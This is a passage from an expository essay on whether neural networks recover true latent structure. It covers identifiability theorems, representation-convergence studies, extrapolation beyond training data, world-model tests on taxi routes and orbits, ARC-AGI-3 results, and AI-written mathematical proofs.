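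The view that the structure was already in the text is strongest for models that only predict human text. By the data-processing inequality, reorganising text cannot recover a fact that left no trace in it, such as the position of a village nobody mentioned. The view fits less well when a system also learns from the results of its own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, because those results were never in human text.

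## Can the true latent variables be recovered, and do different networks recover the same ones?

Gurnee and Tegmark could check the map in Llama-2 because people already knew where the cities were. Researchers usually don't know the true latent variables. Mathematicians can still ask whether the data determine those variables, and experimenters can test whether very different networks learn the same representation.

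### Why data alone are not enough

Suppose that photographs of a ball differ in only two ways, the ball's size z₁ and its brightness z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) / 2π

Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The density depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard Gaussians, just as size and brightness are. Any photograph g(z₁, z₂) could equally have come from u₁ and u₂, through a process that rotates them back and then applies g. A learner therefore can't tell from any number of photographs whether balls vary in size and brightness or in two equal mixtures of both.

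Statisticians call latent variables identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions determine them, up to a known set of transformations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that when g is linear, only Gaussian variables prevent identification. If size and brightness were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points (z₁, z₂) would fill a square, and the rotation would turn it into a diamond. At the tip of the diamond where u₁ = √2, u₂ has to be zero, so the rotated variables depend on each other. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent variables, so it can reject the rotated ones.

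Cameras aren't linear, and for nonlinear processes the trouble returns whatever the distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without limits on g there is "always an infinity of solutions", and published the full results in a journal a year later. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes one of their constructions, which works for any two recorded variables. Let x₁ be a person's height and x₂ their weight, and define

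u = P(weight ≤ x₂, given height x₁)

The variable u is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so u is independent of height. Height and u together determine weight, so they account for all the data. But weight and the person's height percentile among people of the same weight are also independent and account for the data equally well. A learning method that only requires the causes to be independent therefore can't determine whether height or weight is fundamental.

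Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that no method can learn disentangled representations, which keep each latent variable separate, from unlabelled data without inductive biases on both the models and the data. This is again because matching percentiles can turn any continuous variable into a Gaussian one. If we do this to all the latent variables, rotate them, and reverse the matching, the new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each is a mixture of all the old ones.

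They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets whose true factors they knew. The methods produced the properties that their loss functions encouraged, but without labels there seemed to be no way to tell which models were well disentangled. Better disentanglement didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the usual measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

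These theorems rule out recovery only for a learner that makes no assumptions. Every learner needs some, so the useful question is which assumptions are enough for recovery.

### What restores recovery

Time is often enough. Suppose the photographs are frames of a video, in which size changes slowly and brightness flickers. Successive values of z₁ have a correlation of 0.9, and successive values of z₂ a correlation of 0.1. Size in one frame says nothing about brightness in the next. But for the rotated variables, the correlation between u₁ in one frame and u₂ in the next is

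(0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4

so a learner can reject them, because each helps to predict the other. If size and brightness changed at the same speed, the difference would be zero and the rotation would be undetectable again.

Labels can work similarly. Suppose that in pictures labelled "outdoors", brightness has a variance of 4 and size a variance of 1. Within that group, the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which shows that they are mixtures. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* extends this idea to nonlinear processes, using another recorded variable such as a class label or the time. Interventions also help, because changing only the lighting changes just one of the true variables but both u₁ and u₂. Paired views, such as recordings of one scene by two sensors with unrelated errors, can help as well.

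These small examples deal only with rotations. Excluding every nonlinear distortion takes a theorem, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves one for a method that people use in practice.

### A theorem about paired views

In 2025, Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA, a way of training networks without labels. It gives the network two views of the same thing, such as two frames of a video, and trains it to represent them similarly. A network could do this by giving every input the same representation, so LeJEPA also requires the representations to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

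Klindt and colleagues consider a world with N independent standard Gaussian latent variables. The latents z′ behind the second view are a noisy version of the latents z behind the first:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. As before, the data are g(z), with g unknown. The network f turns them into a representation, h(z) = f(g(z)). Training minimises

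E|h(z′) − h(z)|²

subject to h(z) being standard Gaussian. Because that condition fixes the variances, the loss equals

2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′) hᵢ(z)]

and minimising it means making each hᵢ as strongly correlated across the two views as possible.

The proof then compares linear and nonlinear functions of the latents. Any function with mean 0 and variance 1 is a sum of uncorrelated pieces called Hermite polynomials, and a piece of degree d has a correlation of exactly ρᵈ across the two views. For ρ = 0.9:

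| Degree | Examples | Correlation between views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁, or a weighted sum of latents | 0.9 |
| 2 | (z₁² − 1)/√2, or the product z₁z₂ | 0.81 |
| 3 | (z₁³ − 3z₁)/√6 | 0.729 |

If w_d is the share of hᵢ's variance that comes from pieces of degree d, its correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1, so this sum can't exceed ρ, and it reaches ρ only when w₁ = 1. Every nonlinear distortion therefore makes the loss worse. The best representation is linear, and the Gaussian condition leaves only

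h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

Training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bounded the error for imperfect networks. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum and ε the error in the covariances. Then some Q exists for which the mean squared difference between h(z) and Qz is at most

D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

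In an example with one latent variable, 90% of the representation's variance comes from the linear piece and 10% from the quadratic one. Its correlation is 0.891, compared with 0.9 for a purely linear representation, which raises the loss by 0.018. With ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11, while the actual error is about 0.103.

Klindt and colleagues proved that among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and no change in distribution between views, only those with Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery of the latents. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian variables are the ones that can't be separated.

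The researchers ran simulations in which an invertible network scrambled up to 4,096 latent variables. Linear probes on the scrambled data recovered the variables with an R² of 0.73–0.78. Probes on LeJEPA's representation reached an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables, and for 4,096 with larger training batches. The researchers gave the trained network an architecture matched to the scrambling process, so these results confirm the theorem but provide little evidence about networks without such a match.

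A harder test used a simulated robot arm. The latent variables were the angles of its two joints, and the network received only pictures. When the researchers drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution, with ρ = 0.99, R² was 0.95. When the pictures came from an arm moving towards goals, the angles accounted for at most half of the variation in the representation. Linear probes could still predict the angles from the representation with an R² of about 0.8 at the best spacing between frames. The goal-directed movements broke several assumptions at once, since the angles weren't Gaussian and the joints moved at different speeds. The experiment therefore can't show which violation caused the worse result.

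### Who supplies the assumptions?

In the robot experiment, the arm and the camera stayed the same, and recovery depended on how someone had chosen to move the arm. Designers make similar choices when they train networks on single photographs. Video already contains related views, but with photographs people usually create the second view by data augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring the first.

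Klindt and colleagues admit that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the world's latents are Gaussian, but they argue that many useful variables are sums of many small influences, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. The assumption that latents are independent is at least as doubtful. Boats usually appear on water, for example, so the type of object in a photograph isn't independent of its background. Klindt and colleagues leave dependent latents as an open problem.

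These assumptions are still very general. Assuming Gaussian variables and related views doesn't specify what a joint is or how its angle affects the pixels. If the assumptions hold, the network has to learn that from the data. Researchers don't even need to specify the number of latents in advance, because the spread of the representation stops growing in step with its size once the size exceeds the true number.

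The network learns the space of possible balls from the data, but people choose the axes that divide it into size and brightness. The theorem does not solve the 45-degree problem, so the network may represent two mixtures of size and brightness. A linear probe can separate them, but only because someone trains it with labels that give the true sizes and brightnesses.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

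No theorem of this kind covers the large networks in everyday use, so researchers compare them with one another instead. Culcu points out that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do. As vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between examples in increasingly similar ways. The paper suggests that the models are heading towards "a shared statistical model of reality", which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

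A vision model and a language model have different inputs and different numbers of activations, so nobody can compare their activations one by one. The solution is to compare relations between examples. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and looked for each example's ten nearest neighbours in both representations. Their measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours in common:

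mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

N(i) and N′(i) are the k nearest neighbours of example i in the two models. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1), which is about 1% here.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the pairs. Subtract the average from each model's activations and let K_ij be the dot product of examples i and j in one model, and K′_ij the same in the other. Then

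CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ K′_ij²)

with each sum running over all pairs. It is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional.

Huh and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. An idealised learner trained to recognise which observations occur together learns representations whose similarities equal log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))], plus a constant. A table of these values is close to the word table that put the months on a circle. If every sensor records events without losing information, the table is the same for pictures and for text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but objects that a statistical model of events isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The assumption that sensors lose nothing seems a bigger problem, since the caption "a dog on a beach" fits many different photographs.

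### How much agreement is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size distorts these measurements in two ways. CKA rises with the number of activations, even for unrelated models. For example, if each model's activations are spread evenly over 500 directions, CKA on 1,024 randomly matched pictures and captions averages about 500/1,023, or 0.49. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

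Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions many times, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly similarity followed the language models' ability:

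| Measure | What has to match | Correlation with ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities of all pairs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | Which examples are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Different models increasingly placed the same examples near each other, but the distances between those examples did not become more similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods.

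### Neighbours, trees and distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two respects, because mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate the two. As a global measure without distances they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. For 1,024 examples it has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

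All 204 pairs agreed more than chance would predict, and larger models generally agreed more. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls when the models disagree about its length:

exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ)

Here d and d′ are the two lengths, rescaled to be comparable, and τ sets the tolerance. With τ = 0.1, a 10% mismatch reduces the weight to 0.39. At that setting, 39% of the neighbour agreement and 35% of the tree agreement remained. With τ = 0.01, less than 6% of either remained, and the trend with model size flattened. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which examples are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

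A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) weakened the global half of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each example to its nearest neighbour. In the models studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. The remaining links also matched more often than expected by chance, but the paper did not establish a trend with model size.

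The results of Shi and colleagues also leave open the possibility of global convergence. Calibrating the best match over all layers subtracts a threshold that depends on the layers with the most widely spread activations, and this threshold can grow faster than the score. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family it hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. However, two of the families had only three sizes each, which is very little evidence for a trend.

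The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. When Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, the correlation with size at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ family was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. A conclusion about reality shouldn't depend on such a step. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation combines a model with the examples it receives, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment.

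Measured agreement also depends on the number of examples. Sophia Koepke and colleagues had reported that neighbour overlap falls sharply on large test sets. Shi and colleagues found that a typical vision model and language model shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours on 256 photographs, but only 0.85% on 16,384. This is partly because the ten nearest of 16,384 photographs are much more alike than the ten nearest of 256, which makes the test stricter. Chance agreement falls even faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%. On the larger set, the models still agree far more than unrelated ones would, but on average they share fewer than one close neighbour for every ten photographs.

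### Agreement without discovery

Agreement would be better evidence of discovery if the networks were independent. Networks that are built or trained alike can agree because they share a fault. The models in these comparisons are all transformers, trained largely on material that people put online. Some of the vision models were trained on captions or human labels, and people who knew what was in the pictures wrote the test captions. Models trained on text by the same writers can also share those writers' distortions, such as Wikipedia's emphasis on the World Wars.

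Captions and labels can't fully explain the agreement. The 17 vision models included versions of MAE and DINOv2, which learn from images alone, and these versions also agreed with every language model more than chance would predict. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that the agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions controls for accidental matches, but it can't distinguish the structure of the world from habits that photographers and writers share. The same paper offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. The evidence fits this reading better, and the process that generates captions includes the people who write them.

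Design can create or destroy agreement even when the data are identical. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, small networks that compress an input x with a table of weights E and reconstruct it with another table W:

x̂ = WEx

For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ gives the same output, since V⁻¹V cancels. But the internal representation changes from Ex to VEx, which can stretch and skew it. The data can't determine V, which is the identifiability problem again.

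With plain gradient descent, V depended on the random starting weights. None of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours or distances, regardless of the amount of data. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights, or started with very small ones, runs agreed reliably with about 4,000 or more examples. The penalty made the networks agree without adding any information about the world. In larger networks trained on small photographs, two training objectives led to different neighbours in all 64 pairs of runs, even with 500,000 images.

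### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw the same picture in very different ways. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces the picture, a roughly symmetrical skull.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce pictures of a skull that look identical. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program created variations by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons. The researchers gave the second network the same architecture but random weights, then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

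Because the input is just a position, each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show disorderly patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture in ways that have no recognisable meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles the two sides separately, and "entangled", because changing one thing disturbs others.

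Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network represents symmetry in rotated form, like the mixtures of size and brightness. They redrew the activations along their main directions of variation and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, whereas random changes to the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations. They found the same contrast for two other pictures.

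The difference seems to come from the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The visitors contributed to this because people tend to like symmetrical pictures, but they never saw or designed the network's internals. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave the same evolutionary program Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing among the pictures. The resulting networks were larger and more cluttered than the originals, which suggests that gradient descent isn't the only cause of the difference.

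The experiment proves that networks with identical behaviour can have different internals, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. The skull network trained on every pixel of one picture, so it gained little from using the picture's symmetry. A model that has to draw millions of faces would gain a lot from using symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether symmetry eventually appears in the network's internals, but they did not run this experiment. Ordinary training can find a unified solution, as it did for modular addition, although they point out that this success depended on the penalty on large weights and the amount of data.

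Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. They cite tests in which GPT-3 (2020) answered each question three times. It always added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but failed at the same task with words. The researchers infer that the models used separate procedures where one would have been enough. However, three attempts are very few, and a single procedure could also fail if the model misread some of its inputs. They cite more direct evidence from inside a Claude model, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers near 40 and 50.

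GPT-4 added up the animals correctly. It may have learned one general way of adding, or enough separate ones to cover every case people tried. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

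## Does the learned structure hold beyond the training data?

A network that has learned one general way of adding should correctly add numbers unlike those in its training data, whereas one that has learned many separate procedures should fail on some of them. But a new case can lie beyond the training data in several senses. It may fall outside the region that the training points surround. It may come from a different distribution, as when a model trained on ordinary car journeys is tested on routes with a closed street. Or it may be something that nobody knew, such as the proof of an open conjecture.

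### Outside the hull

The region that the training inputs x₁, x₂ and so on surround has an exact definition. Their convex hull is the set of all their averages:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as predicting for a point inside the hull and extrapolation as predicting for a point outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points practically always lie outside.

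A short calculation shows why. Suppose each input is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and a new input x lies inside the hull of N training inputs. Then x is an average of the training inputs, so x · x is the same average of the products x · xᵢ. An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one training input must satisfy

x · xᵢ ≥ |x|²

But x · xᵢ / |x| is itself a standard Gaussian number, and |x| is usually about √d. With d = 100, some training input would have to lie about 10 standard deviations out in the direction of x. Allowing for the variation in |x|, the probability that x lies inside the hull is at most

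N / 2^(1 + d/2)

For a million training examples and d = 100, that probability is less than one in two billion. To have an even chance, we would need at least 2⁵⁰ examples, or about 10¹⁵.

Pixel values in a photograph depend on one another, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They ran the images through a network trained on ImageNet, picked some of its 512 activations at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images in the space of those activations.

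| Images | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Judging by the ImageNet figures, which used a million training images, new examples fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when a learned representation replaces the pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already drawn a similar conclusion from the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary.

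This refutes the claim that networks succeed only because new cases lie between old ones in this literal sense. But networks could still be averaging, since the nearest-neighbour method returns an average of training answers for any input, inside the hull or outside it. The result is also compatible with Chollet's view that networks move between known cases along a curved surface. For example, if 360 training points are spaced one degree apart on a circle of radius 1, a new point on the circle halfway between two of them is outside the hull, because the straight line joining its neighbours cuts inside the circle. The new point is only 0.00004 outside the hull, and almost any method could handle it.

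Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect with data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. They conclude that whether a point lies inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. By the same reasoning, going outside the hull is not an achievement in itself. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires going outside the hull even with 64 features, but only to a limited extent.

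### When interpolation is enough

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein accept that networks interpolate but deny that this is a weakness. They argue that a flexible model with dense enough examples can generalise by interpolation without extracting the rules behind the data, and that brains work this way too. By interpolation they mean predicting from similar known cases, so their argument doesn't depend on whether a new case falls inside the convex hull of the training data.

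Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, describes a method for which one can prove something like this. It averages the answers of the k nearest training examples, with weights

wᵢ = log(r_(k+1) / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest example. The weight grows without limit as rᵢ approaches zero, so the predictions pass exactly through every training answer, including any errors in it. (Statisticians often call this "interpolation" as well.) The prediction is still an average in the strict sense. Yet as the number of examples grows, its error approaches the lowest that any method could achieve.

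The difficulty is the number of examples. For functions that change at a limited rate, the number needed to come within ε of the best possible error grows roughly as

(1/ε)^(1 + d/2)

With ε = 0.1, this comes to about a million examples for 10 dimensions and 10⁵¹ for 100. Dense sampling is therefore feasible only if the data actually vary in just a few ways, which Mitra thinks may be true of natural images. Outside the range of its examples, the method's prediction levels off, much as the kernel average did when it predicted 9 instead of 36.

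Mitra also explains brains differently, arguing that animals learn from modest amounts of data and that their genes already encode much of the brain's wiring. If so, dense sampling during an animal's life can't fully explain how it generalises.

### Directions without a coherent map

Data from a different distribution is a harder test, because a model can do very well on familiar cases for reasons that don't apply to new ones. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination, taken from records of taxi rides, and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances (to imitate traffic), and a third from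 random walks.

The models' routes were valid 96–99% of the time for starts and destinations that hadn't appeared together in training. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the current intersection in over 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why a high rate of legal moves can mislead. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions because a column is rarely full, even though the program contains no information about the board. Two different positions may also allow the same moves for many turns before their legal moves differ.

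The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

They also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route couldn't follow the real ones. The maps contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the random-walk model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan than the model's was. Occasional random errors alone therefore don't explain the model's map.

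Next, they forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes broke down when a driver was off the shortest route, a situation absent from its training data. The random-walk model was trained on many such situations and handled them well, even though its reconstructed map was also impossible. So an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. The reconstructed maps probably exaggerate the practical damage, since one wrong turn is enough to add a false street. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where the network trained on random games handled forced moves well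 and the one trained on championship games did not.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could go from accurate predictions to the law behind them, as astronomers did between Kepler and Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

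They then gave the model a new task with few examples and studied how it filled in the rest. With so few examples, the result depends heavily on the model's inductive bias. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour answers that depend on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. The new task was to predict the gravitational force, which by Newton's law has the strength

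F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

After further training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, on its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none matched Newton's law.

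For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a method that predicts the force from the two most similar examples, measuring similarity by the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. Predicting from similar examples was evidently enough to reproduce the law when the method was given the right features.

Missing information about mass doesn't explain these failures. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone. But in the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass didn't matter, and in the larger test, they gave the model two true values for each new system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses, and symbolic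 regression still gave an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

A smaller version of the experiment tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit, with the force values for 10 of them, and had to supply the other values. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models also had to recognise the problem. Most of their answers were poor, although their training text covered gravity.

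The same work also contains evidence that structure learned by predicting sequences can transfer to a new task, despite the orbit model's failure. Prior training on Othello moves raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how people had encoded the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for distant ones. Even from the trained model's token vectors, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, so a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distances this inaccurately has little chance of computing 1/r².

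Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors instead of letting them accumulate. They then varied how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
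| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Newton's laws explain the switch. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r_(t+1) ≈ 2r_t − r_(t−1) + a(r_t) · Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. A network with only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

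The ellipse is also real structure, since planets do move in ellipses. The network with more positions also made better predictions. A model that hasn't learned Newton's law may therefore still have discovered something, and training it only to predict orbits doesn't favor learning the force over the ellipse. But the ellipse is of little use for problems other than orbits.

The success with forces is also limited. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, every planet circled the same fixed star, so the force depended on position alone. They used probes to look for the force and did not repeat the harder test of adapting the model to a new task with few examples. They also chose to include only the two most recent positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two. Someone investigating an unknown law could guess that the recent past is enough, but wouldn't know how much of it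 to include.

Other researchers have built in more physics. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar orbit model to predict angular momentum as well, which stays constant along each orbit. This improved the orbits it generated, even though the part that predicted angular momentum was not used to generate them. In a separate experiment, networks forecast a pendulum's motion for 20 seconds from two pictures. Replacing step-by-step prediction with equations of motion, in which the network learned only the energy function, reduced the typical error from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. People supplied the form of these equations, and the networks also trained on the pendulum's true positions and velocities. Christou and colleagues still found limits when they changed the physical conditions.

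### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles new kinds of problems. Chollet (2026) introduced the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, examined 160 attempts by two of these systems. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. They often identified correctly what one action did but formed a false model of the whole game, much as the taxi model produced legal turns but implied a map with impossible streets.

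By September 2026, the test was close to solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In its notes, the model made up a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3" for a planned change to a mechanism.

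Some systems make their model of a game fully explicit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one system, Tycho, that scored 100% on the public games in July. Tycho can write a game's rules as a program, test them against what has happened so far and use them to plan.

These results count against the view that AI systems can't deal with anything unlike their training data, but they fit the exception Chollet makes for systems that search or adjust while working on a problem. The network's weights don't change during a game, and what it learns about the rules goes into its notes and reasoning. Training must have given it a general ability to describe rules and correct those descriptions. It is less certain how new the games were to GPT-6 Astra, because developers can train on the public games or on imitations of them. ARC Prize also says that the games have fixed rules and clear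 goals, so they don't represent how open-ended the real world is.

### Proofs that nobody had

The designers of the ARC games knew the solutions. In 2026, AI systems also proved mathematical results that nobody had known.

One of these concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from an n-by-n table of numbers. Both add up products of n entries, one from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The signs make shortcuts possible, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a fixed power of n. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

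Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof on 23 November. As Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c, while OpenAI's gives the same formula with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k · log n), so both bounds eventually exceed it.

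Another result settles the invariant subspace problem. Every square matrix of complex numbers, two by two or larger, maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared magnitudes have a finite sum also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. In December, Anthropic released a counterexample found by Claude. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate proof-checking programs accepted it.

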